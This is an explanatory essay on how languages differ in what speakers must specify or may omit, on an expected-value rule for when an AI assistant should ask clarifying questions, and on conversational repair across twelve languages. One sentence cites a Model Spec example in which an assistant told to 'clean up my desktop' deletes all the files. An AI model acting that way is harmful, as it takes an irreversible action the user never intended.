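# How languages and cultures differ in what they leave unsaid and in when it is proper to ask

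## Unclear requests and the choice between asking and guessing

An unclear request leaves its recipient to work out part of what the requester wants. Most requests are unclear to some degree. In the message "Book us a table by the bank for Friday, and tell me how much to tip," "the bank" could mean a riverbank or a bank branch, and "us" could mean two people or nine. The right tip depends on the country, which the sender doesn't name. The sender also doesn't say whether the dinner is for a birthday or a job interview, which would matter when choosing the restaurant.

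A friend in the same town would probably understand an unclear request without noticing that it was unclear. A new colleague or a piece of software has to guess or ask a clarifying question. Linguists study how languages differ in what speakers may leave out, and anthropologists study how communities differ in whether they find it helpful, tiresome or rude to be asked a question in return. These differences now matter for AI assistants, because one assistant may serve people with very different habits of asking and answering. Its designers need a *clarification policy*, a rule for when the assistant asks, when it guesses, and when it answers while stating its assumption.

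### What can be unclear

"The bank" is *ambiguous* because it has two or more distinct meanings and the hearer must pick one. "Us" is *underspecified* because it has one general meaning that leaves a detail open, here the number of people. In everyday speech, people call both "ambiguous". In *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*, the linguists Zwicky and Sadock contrast "They saw her duck", where "duck" is either a bird or a movement, with "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State", which leaves open whether the sister is older or younger than the speaker. One of their tests is to deny one meaning while asserting the other. "That isn't a dog; it's a bitch" makes sense because "dog" can mean any canine or only a male one. "That isn't a lion; it's a lioness" is a contradiction, so "lion" has only the general meaning.

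Some languages have separate words for an older and a younger sister. Zwicky and Sadock point out that this does not show that the English word "sister" is ambiguous, since a word in one language may lack a distinction that speakers of another have to make.

If someone misreads an ambiguous request, the requester gets something they didn't ask for. When a request is underspecified, someone can do exactly what it says and still disappoint the requester. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of ordering filet mignon, which doesn't specify whether the meat should be cooked or raw. A diner who gets it raw will be annoyed, but a butcher's customer will not.

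The tip is a case of *locale ambiguity*, where the answer depends on a country or region that the request does not name. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) uses questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?" and "When does the tax year end?" Despite its name, locale ambiguity is closer to underspecification, since "emergency phone number" means the same thing in Ohio and in Kenya and only the number differs. It merits a separate term because the gap is easy to overlook from inside one country. The language of the request can still leave many possible countries. Mor-Lan and colleagues count 29 with French as an official language, so a question in French about the tax year could come from Switzerland or Haiti.

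A request can be clearly worded and still leave its purpose unclear. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer in a bar who asks, "What drinks do you have?" The bartender understands the words but cannot tell whether the customer wants a cocktail or something without alcohol, and so does not know which drinks to list.

The psychologist Herbert Clark described understanding as a series of levels. The hearer must attend to the speaker, hear the words, recognise what the speaker means, and take up what the speaker proposes to do. In *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications*, Benotti and Blackburn (2021) sort clarifying questions by the level at which the problem occurs. "What did you say?" concerns hearing, and "Do I take the stairs up or down?" concerns the action itself. Questions about the action were more common when the hearer had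 to follow instructions. They made up only 2 per cent of clarification requests in a collection of general conversation in British English, but 22 per cent when German speakers gave each other instructions for building a model plane, and more than half when one American student guided another through a virtual world.

### Asking, guessing and stating an assumption

Someone who receives an unclear request can ask what it means, guess silently, or answer while stating the assumption ("I've booked for two; tell me if there are more of you"). If the request has only a few possible meanings, the answer can cover all of them.

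Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, looked for these responses in three AI research agents, systems that search the literature and write long reports. They took detailed research questions and removed or blurred information such as the place, the period or the technical terms. Most often the agents went ahead without any sign of noticing a gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, the answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than the answers without. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have recognised mainly the serious gaps. If so, the comparison is not evidence that stating an assumption does harm. They also scored only a single answer, and much of the benefit of stating an assumption comes afterwards, when the requester spots the mistake and corrects it.

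### The ask-or-guess rule

A simple version of the choice, between asking and guessing, needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the best guess is right;
- *L*, the loss if it is wrong;
- *c*, the cost of asking, which is time plus any social cost;
- *a*, the chance that the question brings a usable answer.

A guess goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so guessing costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Asking costs *c* whatever happens. With probability *a* the requester gives a usable answer and the risk of loss disappears. With probability 1 − *a* the question yields nothing, the recipient falls back on the original guess, and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L* again. Asking therefore costs *c* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)*L*. Comparing the two totals, it is better to ask when

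*c* < *a*(1 − *p*)*L*.

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the general principle behind the formula above, the value of information, in a 1961 book on statistical decisions. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents that receive requests such as "book a flight to London". The agent considers several possible intentions and questions. For each question, it estimates how much the answer would improve its best action on average, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is positive. The formula above is the special case of one question and a guess that is either right or wrong. *CATWAY* (2026) contains a similar condition for robots that receive spoken or written instructions, requiring the answer to reduce the loss from the decision by more than the penalty for asking.

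A cruder policy is to ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed level, using only *p*. Dong and colleagues compared the two policies in a guessing game that mixed low stakes (naming an animal, worth 1 point) with high stakes (diagnosing a disease, worth 10). With a small penalty per question, their method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold they could find. The difference matters most when a mistake is hard to undo, because even a small chance of it then justifies a question. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

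In the restaurant example, suppose the assistant is 80 per cent sure that "the bank" is the building, and that a booking in the wrong place would take the requester ten minutes to cancel and rebook. Then *p* = 0.8 and *L* = 10, and guessing wastes 2 minutes on average. If the requester gives a usable answer nine times in ten, *a* = 0.9, and the threshold is 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8. The assistant should ask if the question is less trouble than losing 1.8 minutes. The table starts with a question that is as much trouble as losing 1 minute, then changes one term at a time.

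| Change | *p* | *a* | *c* | Cost of guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | Ask |
| The question is more awkward | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.7 | Guess |
| Usable answers are rarer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | Guess |
| The guess is safer | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | Guess |

The request and the damage from a mistake are the same in every row. Two assistants could follow the same rule correctly and still behave in opposite ways because they were dealing with different people.

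### Where languages and cultures enter

Grammar and shared background affect how much a listener has to guess. Some languages have separate words for older and younger sisters, so their speakers specify something that the English word "sister" leaves open. Shared background can settle a point without words, as when a butcher knows that a customer wants the meat raw.

Politeness affects *c*. A question may take about the same time everywhere, but asking a superior can also make the asker look incompetent, a risk that Tsvilodub and colleagues mention but do not measure. In other settings, people welcome questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had people in the United States discuss their own health concerns with AI systems. In interviews, participants valued questions about their situation even when these delayed the answer by several turns. In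 a blinded comparison with 130 people, participants rated a system built to ask such questions as more helpful than an ordinary one. Someone with a worrying symptom may see a question as a sign of attention, which would make *c* very small or even negative.

The chance that a reply settles a clarifying question, *a*, depends on how people habitually answer. Asked "How many of you?", one person gives a number and another says "whatever is easiest". Measurements of this are scarce, but *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports one from healthcare professionals who questioned a clinical database in ordinary language. The system asked for clarification again after 13.0 per cent of the users' replies to a clarifying question. If every such follow-up meant that the first reply had failed, *a* would be about 0.87, but some follow-ups may have concerned a different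 detail.

A requester who has not yet decided what they want also lowers *a*. In an invented case from *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), an employee is told to look into the Henderson account and writes a risk analysis. The manager rejects it but cannot explain what would have been right, then wants someone to call the client instead, and finally settles on a short summary for a meeting. A careful question at the start would probably have achieved little, since the manager did not yet know what they wanted.

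Some evidence suggests that people weigh doubt and consequences together, at least roughly. In the first of two experiments by Tsvilodub and colleagues, 125 native English speakers from the United States and Britain chose replies to questions like the one in the bar. They were more likely to ask when they could not tell what the customer preferred and the menu was long. When the menu was short, they tended to recite all of it. The second experiment used instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Going from one cabinet to two raised participants' rated likelihood of asking by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, and a third cabinet added nothing. People would produce this pattern if they asked whenever their doubt passed a certain threshold. Participants were also more likely to ask when a mistake would do more damage, such as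 breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, but only by about 4 points. Both experiments were in English, and neither varied how undesirable it was to ask, which politeness affects.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule is an idealisation, and its most awkward assumption may be that the recipient knows *p*. Someone who has heard of only one bank in town will put *p* at 1 and never ask. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. If a language model has information about only one of the films, it has no second reading to ask about, however low its threshold for asking. In their tests, larger models found more of the valid answers, but even the strongest missed many.

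The formula also requires *L* and *c* to be in the same unit. Minutes work for a restaurant booking, but not for every case. Tsvilodub and colleagues see no obvious common unit for the time wasted by an overlong answer and the damage to a broken door, and an insult is no easier to quantify.

In the formula, an unusable answer does no harm beyond the burden of asking, because the recipient returns to the original guess. *CAPTURE* (2026) instead models replies that are sometimes wrong but that the agent acts on anyway, so always asking carries both the burden of the question and the risk of a false reply. A requester who agrees to a suggested reading out of politeness would be giving such a reply.

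Finally, the rule covers only one question at a time. Each further question may well raise *c*, as the requester loses patience, and bring a smaller gain. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) includes the same expectation of diminishing returns. A long run of questions might also raise or lower the requester's trust in the assistant, which the formula leaves out.

Answering even a couple of clarifying questions can change how people treat an assistant's recommendations. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half of the participants answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement explicitly stated in the scenario. Those who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time checking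 and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They were more likely to miss errors in the parts of the decision that a question had covered. For example, someone who had just said who should install the lock would be more likely to accept a plan that followed this choice but missed the installation deadline. A question can therefore prevent one mistake and make others more harmful, whereas the formula uses the same *L* whether or not the assistant asks.

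## What grammars require speakers to say and what they let them omit

In any language a speaker can say whether a guest is a man or a woman, or whether a brother is older or younger, but in some languages it is hard to mention the guest or the brother without saying so. The linguist Roman Jakobson argued in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959) that languages differ essentially in what speakers must convey, not in what they may convey.

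Jakobson gives the example of the English sentence "I hired a worker." A translator into Russian needs two facts that the sentence does not supply. The verb is *nanjal* if the hiring is complete and *nanimal* if it is not, and the noun is *rabotnika* for a man and *rabotnicu* for a woman. The Russian sentence, in turn, does not show whether the English should be "a worker" or "the worker", and whether it should be "hired" or "have hired".

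The claim that people can say anything in any language rests on their ability to work around missing words and forms. Jakobson mentions speakers of Chukchi, in north-eastern Siberia, who called a screw a "rotating nail" and chalk "writing soap". Old Russian had a noun form for exactly two of something, such as two brothers, and speakers of a language without that form can add the word "two". But a workaround takes extra words, and the speaker has to think of it. Someone who has never had to specify a worker's sex may well leave it out, even when the listener needs to know.

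### Obligatory marking

Marking is *obligatory* when speakers must choose between forms even when the difference doesn't matter to them. Dahl and Velupillai, in *The Past Tense*, give the example "The temperature was below zero yesterday at noon." "Yesterday" already places the event in the past, but an English speaker still has to say "was".

When a grammatical form is obligatory, leaving it out also conveys information. An English speaker who mentions "the village" means exactly one. In Baka, a language of Cameroon, *gba-o* means "villages", but the plural ending is optional, so *gba* can mean one village or several. Haspelmath's *Occurrence of Nominal Plurality* gives this example and a more extreme one from Shigatse Tibetan, whose nouns have no plural. The word *ri* means "mountain" or "mountains", and a speaker who wants to be explicit adds a numeral or a word like "many". *Ri* leaves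 number unspecified, just as the English "sister" does not specify whether she is older or younger.

Haspelmath's survey is a chapter of the *World Atlas of Language Structures* (WALS), a collection of maps for which linguists classified languages from published grammars. In WALS, a language with a few hundred speakers counts as much as Mandarin, so the totals show how common a grammatical pattern is among languages, which can differ greatly from how many people use it. The chapters also use different samples of languages.

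### What speakers of different languages have to specify

Haspelmath classified 291 languages by their plurals. In 133 of them, including English, the plural is obligatory for all nouns. Another 28 have no plural, and in 75 it is always optional, though some of these have it only for nouns that refer to people. Optional plurals are especially common in East and Southeast Asia. The figure of 133 may be too high, because many grammars do not say whether the plural is obligatory, and Haspelmath usually assumed that it was.

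Some grammars drop the plural when another word makes it redundant. Speakers of Lezgian, in the Caucasus, must use the plural for "birds" but cannot use it after a numeral, so "ten birds" is *c'ud nük'*, literally "ten bird".

Japanese speakers can leave out the subject of a sentence. Dryer's *Japanese / Expression of Pronominal Subjects* gives the example *tegami o yonda*, which consists of "letter", a particle that marks the object, and "read" in the past tense. It can mean that I, we, he, she or they read the letter. Speakers can also leave out the object. If someone has just asked about the letter, *yonda* is a complete answer. Mandarin speakers can omit both the subject and the object too. Asked "Did Zhangsan see Lisi?", a person can reply *kànjiàn le*, "saw".

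When speakers omit a subject pronoun, the verb can still narrow down who the subject is. In Spanish, *leyó la carta* has no word for "he" or "she", but the ending of *leyó* rules out "I", "we" and "they". WALS's *Expression of Pronominal Subjects* covers 711 languages, and in 437 of them the verb carries this kind of information. In 82, including English, speakers normally use a separate pronoun. In 61, including Japanese, speakers often omit the pronoun and the verb has no ending to replace it. In *typological studies of pro-drop*, a message to a linguists' mailing list, Dryer (2018) accepts the criticism that this last group is too coarse. It combines languages whose speakers omit pronouns under quite different conditions, and grammars often do not describe those conditions well enough to divide the group.

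When speakers do use a pronoun, it may not show the person's sex. Turkish *o*, Finnish *hän* and Persian *u* can all mean either "he" or "she". Siewierska's *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns* found no gender distinctions in 254 of 378 languages. English has them only in the third person singular, so its speakers can say "I", "you" and "they" without specifying anyone's sex. In 20 of the languages, gender also affects a word for "I", "we" or "you". Hausa, spoken in Nigeria and Niger, has different words for "you" when speaking to a man and to a woman. A person replying in Hausa to a stranger's message may therefore have to guess the stranger's sex, which they would not need to do in English.

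Tense is obligatory in almost all European languages, but 88 of the 222 languages in Dahl and Velupillai's survey do not mark the past grammatically. The Indonesian sentence *Air itu dingin*, word for word "water that cold", can mean that the water is cold or that it was. Yagua, a language of Peru, is at the other extreme, with five degrees of pastness. An English speaker can say "I saw him" however long ago it happened, but a Yagua speaker uses one ending for having seen somebody yesterday and others for events of a few weeks ago, several months ago or the distant past.

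English speakers also have to mark *definiteness*, which is roughly whether they expect the listener to know which thing they mean. "The worker", unlike "a worker", implies that the listener can identify the person. Russian has no articles, so the Russian version of Jakobson's sentence does not specify this.

The English "we" doesn't specify whether the listener is included. Many languages have an *inclusive* "we", meaning "you and I, and perhaps others", and an *exclusive* one, meaning "I and others, but not you". Cysouw's *Inclusive/Exclusive Distinction in Independent Pronouns* reports separate words for the two in 63 of 200 languages. Northern varieties of Chinese have inclusive *zámen* and exclusive *wǒmen*. Lavukaleve, spoken in the Solomon Islands, also distinguishes groups of two from larger groups. Its word *el* means "we two, not including you", so someone who used it to ask for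 a restaurant table would also be giving the size of the party.

Vocabulary, like grammar, can force a choice. A Japanese speaker normally refers to their own brother as *ani* if he is older and *otōto* if he is younger, and Mandarin makes the same distinction with *gēge* and *dìdi*. Other languages' words for relatives can also leave out what English specifies. The Indonesian *adik* means a younger sibling of either sex, so a translator can't tell from the word alone whether to write "brother" or "sister". A translator starting from the English "sister" can't tell whether she is older or younger.

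Perhaps the least familiar distinction for English speakers is how the speaker knows what they are saying. Linguists call a grammatical marker of this an *evidential*. In Turkish, *Ahmet geldi* means that Ahmet came and the speaker saw it, while *Ahmet gelmiş* means that he came but the speaker did not witness it. In Tuyuca, spoken in Colombia and Brazil, the verb in "the motor roared" can show that the speaker heard the motor. De Haan gives these examples in *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality* and found no grammatical evidentials in 181 of 418 languages. Another 166 had markers only for indirect evidence, such as hearsay or inference, and 71 had them for direct evidence as well. An English speaker can add "apparently" or "I saw it myself", but can also leave such phrases out, and a listener who wants to know how the speaker knows then has to ask.

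### One request in three languages

Suppose someone sends this message to an assistant:

- **English:** "My brother's guests have arrived. Please book a table for them."
- **Japanese:** *Ani no okyakusan ga tsukimashita. Seki o yoyaku shite kudasai.* Word for word: "Older brother's guest(s) arrived. Seat(s) reserve please."
- **Mandarin:** *Wǒ gēge de kèrén dào le. Qǐng gěi tāmen dìng yì zhāng zhuōzi.* Word for word: "My older brother's guest(s) arrived. Please for them reserve one table."

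All three are ordinary ways to make the request, but they give the assistant slightly different information.

| Detail | English | Japanese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the brother older or younger? | Open | Older | Older |
| Is there more than one guest? | Yes | Open | Yes, because of *tāmen* ("them") |
| Who is the table for? | The guests | Open | The guests |
| How many tables? | One | Open | One |
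| How many people will eat? | Open | Open | Open |
| When is the table for? | Open | Open | Open |

The Japanese speaker does not say "my", but *ani* usually refers to the speaker's own brother. The speaker also leaves out "for them", because the previous sentence makes it easy to guess. The Mandarin speaker could leave out *gěi tāmen*, "for them", too, and then the Mandarin request, like the Japanese one, would not specify the number of guests. *Tāmen* sounds the same for any group of people, but its usual written form for a group of women differs from the one for men or a mixed group.

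English leaves out the brother's age, which a restaurant does not need. Japanese leaves out whether there is one guest or more than one, which is more relevant because a single guest needs a smaller table than a group. But the English plural only rules out a party of one and does not distinguish two guests from nine. In all three languages, the assistant still needs the number of people and the time. A speaker of any of them could give both in a few words, but no rule of grammar requires it.

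Differences between grammars may therefore have less effect on whether an assistant should ask than a list of missing categories suggests, but they do affect its best guess. "Guests" makes a table for one very unlikely, while *okyakusan* leaves it possible, so a guess of four people would be slightly less safe in Japanese.

### Are some languages more ambiguous overall?

If any language is less clear than others because of what its grammar lets speakers omit, it is probably Riau Indonesian, the everyday Indonesian of a region in eastern Sumatra. Gil (2017), in *Isolating-Monocategorial-Associational Language*, analyses the two-word sentence *ayam makan*, "chicken eat". The English sentence "The chicken is eating" specifies a single, identifiable chicken that is eating now. *Ayam makan* can mean that, but it can also mean that some chickens were eating, that someone is eating the chicken,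 or "where the chicken is eating".

Gil regards this range as vagueness, or underspecification, rather than ambiguity, and explains it with a rule called the *association operator*. When a speaker combines two words, the result means anything associated with the meanings of both. *Ayam makan* therefore means something to do with chicken and eating, and context supplies the rest. Languages such as English have further rules that narrow the meaning, for example by making the noun before the verb the one who eats. Gil argues that Riau Indonesian needs few such rules, and that similar varieties of Indonesian are nearly enough to run a country of more than 200 million people.

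A list of possible readings does not show how likely each one is. After *The Economist* reported on Gil's work in January 2004, a speaker of the Indonesian of Medan, about 300 kilometres away, replied in LINGUIST List's *Gil & Boroditsky* that the most likely of the published readings was that the chicken is eating. In practice, a listener may have little ambiguity to resolve.

Lester and Moscoso del Prado Martín (2015), in *Word order in a grammarless language*, tested whether words in Riau Indonesian follow one another as freely as Gil's analysis seemed to imply. If they do, knowing one word should be little help in predicting the next. They measured how much it helped in a sample of 2,727 words of Riau Indonesian and in 19 samples of spoken American English of about the same size, then shuffled the words and measured again. Knowing the previous word was worth about 0.7 bits more in the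 original texts than in the shuffled ones, and they found no significant difference between the languages. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.)

The result is somewhat at odds with the idea of a language with almost no syntax. But all the Riau Indonesian data came from one speaker, and failing to find a difference with a single sample is weak evidence that there is none. Regular word order also doesn't determine what the words mean together. People could say *ayam makan* in the same order every time and sometimes mean that the chicken is being eaten, not that it is eating.

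To test meaning more directly, Gil, in *Association*, showed people a sentence in their own language with two pictures and asked which picture it described better. Some sentences tested whether people would accept a loose reading, such as one in which a chicken mentioned before the verb "eat" is the thing eaten. By August 2005, more than 1,000 speakers of a dozen languages had taken part. Speakers of languages whose words have a lot of internal structure, such as case endings, almost never accepted the loose readings. Speakers of languages with little such structure and basic subject-verb-object order accepted them to varying degrees. Riau Indonesian speakers were in the middle of this second group, accepting them less often than speakers of the related languages Minangkabau and Sundanese.

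So languages seem to differ in how many interpretations a bare sentence allows, though Riau Indonesian is not the extreme case. It also has more structure than *ayam makan* suggests. In *Hierarchical syntactic structure in Malay/Indonesian* (2024), Gil points out that its speakers, like English speakers, can add relative clauses to a sentence indefinitely, and explains that the earlier work focused on simple combinations of words.

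#### Why an efficient language would be ambiguous

A language that allows many readings is not necessarily worse for communication. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue that any efficient language will be ambiguous as long as context gives information about meaning. Let *H*(*M*) be the average number of bits a listener needs to identify a meaning without any context, and *H*(*M* | *C*) the number needed once the context is known. If context is informative, then

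*H*(*M* | *C*) < *H*(*M*).

A language with no ambiguity has to supply all *H*(*M*) bits in its words, so speakers spend effort on information the listener already has.

Suppose people need to express four equally likely meanings, two about fishing and two about money. Without context, a listener needs two bits to identify one, and an unambiguous language needs four words. If the listener always knows the topic, only two possibilities remain, so one bit is enough. Two words are then enough, as long as each has one fishing meaning and one money meaning, and the language can keep its two shortest words and reuse them. "Bank" works this way for most listeners.

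Piantadosi and colleagues found support for this in English, German and Dutch, where words that are short, common and easy to pronounce tend to have more meanings. But there are far fewer possible short words than long ones, so short words could have more meanings by chance, even if nobody benefited. The three languages are also closely related, so they provide limited evidence about languages in general.

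The paper presents its results as evidence against Noam Chomsky's view that language is not designed for communication. Svenonius, in *Language is only used for communication*, replies that this misunderstands Chomsky, who is interested in language as a biological capacity for structured symbolic computation. Facts about how vocabularies divide meanings among words would not settle how that capacity arose. This objection concerns the origin of language and does little to weaken the argument about efficiency.

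The most important assumption behind a request is that speaker and listener share the same context. This usually holds between friends, which would help explain why people rarely ask about ambiguous words. A newcomer, or an assistant that sees only the text of a message, may lack the context that made the short wording efficient, and then has to guess or ask what the speaker meant.

The theory also allows some languages to be more ambiguous than others. *An Efficient Communication Analysis of Modal Typology* describes a trade-off between simplicity and informativeness. A language with a single expression would be very simple but tell listeners nothing, while one with a separate expression for every thought would be informative but impossibly complex. Research on several areas of vocabulary, including words for relatives, suggests that real languages come close to the best available compromises,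 of which there can be many. A language with one word for "brother" and a language with two can both be efficient, since the first gives speakers less to learn and the second tells listeners more.

#### Information per second

Another way to compare languages is to measure how much information people convey in a given time. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) studied 17 languages from Europe and Asia, including English, Japanese, Mandarin, Turkish and Vietnamese. Ten native speakers of each language read aloud 15 short texts on everyday situations, about 240,000 syllables in all. The researchers measured how fast people spoke and how hard each syllable was to predict from the one before, since a syllable that is easy to predict carries little information.

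The languages ranged from about 5 to 8 bits of information per syllable. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a statement from the French national research centre (CNRS), explains that 5 bits correspond to a choice among 32 possible syllables and 8 bits to a choice among 256. People spoke faster in languages with less information per syllable, and the average rate was close to 39 bits per second. To convey exactly 39 bits per second, a speaker would need 7.8 syllables a second in a 5-bit language and 4.9 in an 8-bit one.

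The study measures how hard syllables are to predict, so it does not show that all languages are equally clear. A syllable can be hard to predict and still tell the listener nothing useful. The ending that shows a Russian worker's sex, for example, counts as information even if the listener has already met her. An omitted Japanese subject adds no syllables and no bits, whether or not the listener can tell who is meant. The study also used prepared texts read aloud, whereas in conversation speakers can leave things out because they know who is listening.

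The measure itself is also open to doubt. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* reports that readers of English, French and Spanish pronounced substantially fewer syllables than the written text contained, so a count taken from the text would overstate how fast they spoke. People reading in a second language also conveyed much less information per second than native speakers, so the figure of 39 bits would not apply to many of the people who write or speak to an assistant in English. Theories of optimal coding predict that speakers spread information fairly evenly across a sentence. Klafka and Yurovsky (2021), in *Characterizing the Typical Information Curves of Diverse Languages*, found that English broadly fit this prediction but many other languages did not.

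None of this research measures how ambiguous a language is overall, and it is not clear that anyone could, because the answer would depend on which distinctions were counted. Relative age, the source of a claim and the size of a group all matter to somebody, and the list has no natural end. It makes more sense to ask whether a particular request in a particular language leaves out something the recipient needs.

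### Gaps that appear in translation

Speakers rarely notice what their own language lets them omit. Jakobson suggests that their attention stays on the distinctions their language requires. An English speaker who says "my brother" is not deliberately leaving out whether the brother is older or younger. The question arises only when someone translates the sentence into a language such as Japanese or Mandarin, where the usual words for "brother" specify which he is.

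Jakobson considers translating the English sentence "She has brothers" into a language with separate forms for two and for more than two. The translator can choose one form and risk being wrong, or write the equivalent of "She has either two or more than two brothers," which is accurate but too formal for such a simple remark.

Sometimes a translator can use a neutral word, such as English "they" for Turkish *o* when the person's sex is unknown. But Mandarin has no equally ordinary word for a single brother of unspecified age, so a translator will often just pick *gēge* (older brother) or *dìdi* (younger brother).

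Readers of a translation can't tell the translator's guesses from what the speaker said. If *okyakusan* becomes "guest", an English-speaking colleague will reasonably book a table for one, because nothing in the translation shows that the number was a guess. Further translations can add more guesses and lose more of the original. Jakobson reports that the Geneva linguist Sergei Karcevski compared this process to a series of unfavourable currency exchanges. Less is lost when a sentence comes with plenty of context, so a single short request is hard to translate accurately.

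Translation can also remove information that the speaker specified. A Turkish speaker might write *Ağabeyimin misafirleri gelmiş*, "My older brother's guests have arrived", using the verb ending for events the speaker did not witness. The usual English translation, "My brother's guests have arrived", omits both that the brother is older and the hint that the news is second-hand. An assistant working from that translation might book a table immediately, whereas someone reading the Turkish would first check that the guests were really there. The assistant might also ask whether the brother is older or younger, and the requester, having already said so, would think it had not read the message.

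The ask-or-guess rule also applies to gaps created by translation. The target grammar forces the translator to choose, but a wrong choice is not necessarily harmful. A translator with no clue to the brother's age may have only about a 0.5 chance of guessing right. But if the sentence is part of a restaurant booking, a wrong guess would do almost no harm, so the translator should pick a word without asking.

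An Indonesian speaker might tell a nurse, *Ibu saya minum obat itu*, word for word "mother my drink medicine that". Depending on context, this could mean that the mother takes the medicine regularly or that she took it earlier, but an interpreter working into English has to choose a tense. If the nurse is deciding whether to give the next dose, a wrong choice could lead to a double dose or a missed one, so the interpreter should ask even when 95 per cent sure.

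Questions of this kind are usually easy to answer, since people know whether their brothers are older or younger, but it is harder to judge how much the questions will bother them. Jakobson notes that an English speaker who said "I hired a worker" might find a question about the worker's sex irrelevant or even indiscreet, though a Russian speaker would already have specified it. The translator can make the question less strange by giving the reason: "Mandarin has different words for an older and a younger brother. Which is he?" In a long document, even questions with explanations would soon become tiresome, because nearly every sentence may force some choice. A translator will usually serve the requester better by asking only about the medicine and accepting that a few older brothers may be translated as younger, or the reverse.

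## How people in different languages signal that they have not understood

People often stop a conversation to ask for clarification, as an interpreter does when asking when a patient took a medicine. In a recording of a Siwu-speaking family in Ghana, a mother asks her son Sesi to get her "the thingy". Sesi says *be*, "what?" She asks for the small pot, and he brings it. Linguists call this *other-initiated repair*, because the hearer signals the problem and the original speaker fixes it. People also repair their own speech without being prompted, as in "Turn left, sorry, right."

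*Other-initiated repair across languages* (Dingemanse and Enfield, 2015) divides such an exchange into three turns. The *trouble source* is the turn that the hearer did not catch or understand, here the request for the thingy. The *signal* is Sesi's "What?", and the *fix* is his mother's second request. The conversation then continues where it stopped. Sesi's mother replaced a vague word with a specific one instead of repeating herself. "What?" did not show whether Sesi had misheard her or didn't know which thing she meant, and her new version dealt with both possibilities.

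### Three formats

A signal can show how much the hearer has understood, which affects how much the speaker has to do. Dingemanse and Enfield distinguish three formats.

An *open request* does not specify what was unclear. In an example from *Other-initiated repair in English* (Kendrick, 2015), Max asks "Are you playing?" just after his friend Jamie has looked at a watch. Jamie says "Huh?", and Max has to ask the whole question again, as "Are you playing footy?"

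A *restricted request* asks about one part of what the speaker said. At a family meal in Kendrick's recordings, someone says that Phillips got very drunk at a reception, and the mother asks, "Who?" She has evidently understood the rest, so the speaker repeats only the name.

A *restricted offer* is a guess for the speaker to confirm or correct. In a conversation in Argentine Sign Language, someone tells a friend about a new job polishing glass. The friend signs "Cars?" with raised eyebrows, which mark a yes-or-no question, and gets a nod. The speaker only has to confirm a correct guess, but has to explain more if the guess is wrong. *Other-initiated repair in Lao* (Enfield, 2015) describes a conversation about sorcery in which one speaker warns that people who break the rules of a certain technique will end up like a particular old woman. The hearer asks, "You mean dead?", and the speaker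 explains that the woman became a vampire.

A restricted offer is a compromise between asking and guessing. The hearer guesses, as someone reluctant to ask would, but the speaker can reject the guess before anyone acts on it.

Hearers can also ask about something the speaker left out. When a Lao speaker asks where a monk went, the hearer first checks, "Today?" But a hearer does not always know what is missing. Lao speakers, like speakers of Japanese and Mandarin, can omit the object of a verb. In one Lao conversation, a woman asks a man about his rice farming, "So you're hiring?" He replies "Huh?", an open signal that does not specify what he has not understood. She asks again and adds the one missing word, *khon*, "people".

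### The twelve-language study

Most early research on repair used English, so it was unclear whether other languages had the same formats. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) compared 12 languages from 8 families: Cha'palaa (Ecuador), Dutch, English, Icelandic, Italian, Lao, Argentine Sign Language, Mandarin, Murrinh-Patha (northern Australia), Russian, Siwu and Yélî Dnye (an island off Papua New Guinea).

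For each language, researchers filmed families and friends talking, often while they ate, cooked or played games, without giving them a topic or task. The researchers took ten-minute segments from as many conversations as possible, so that a few talkative people would not dominate the sample, and searched every segment for repair. They counted a signal only if the original speaker treated it as one, for instance by repeating or confirming something. This excluded the "Really?" that people say when they hear surprising news. They then coded each case for its wording, its place in the conversation and any distractions. They all coded the same set of English examples to check that their coding matched, and used only the categories on which they agreed well enough.

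The 48.5 hours of conversation contained 2,053 signals, or one every 1.4 minutes. All three formats occurred in every language, and together they made up 92 per cent of cases on average. The rest combined formats, as in "Boost? What's a boost?"

These figures show how often people signal trouble, not how often they have it, because researchers cannot count the times a hearer silently guesses or lets an unclear remark pass. Many of the signals also concern trouble hearing rather than understanding. The study therefore cannot show how often people ask when they can hear a request but find it unclear, though it does suggest that among friends a brief question usually does little social harm.

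#### Do people ask as specifically as they can?

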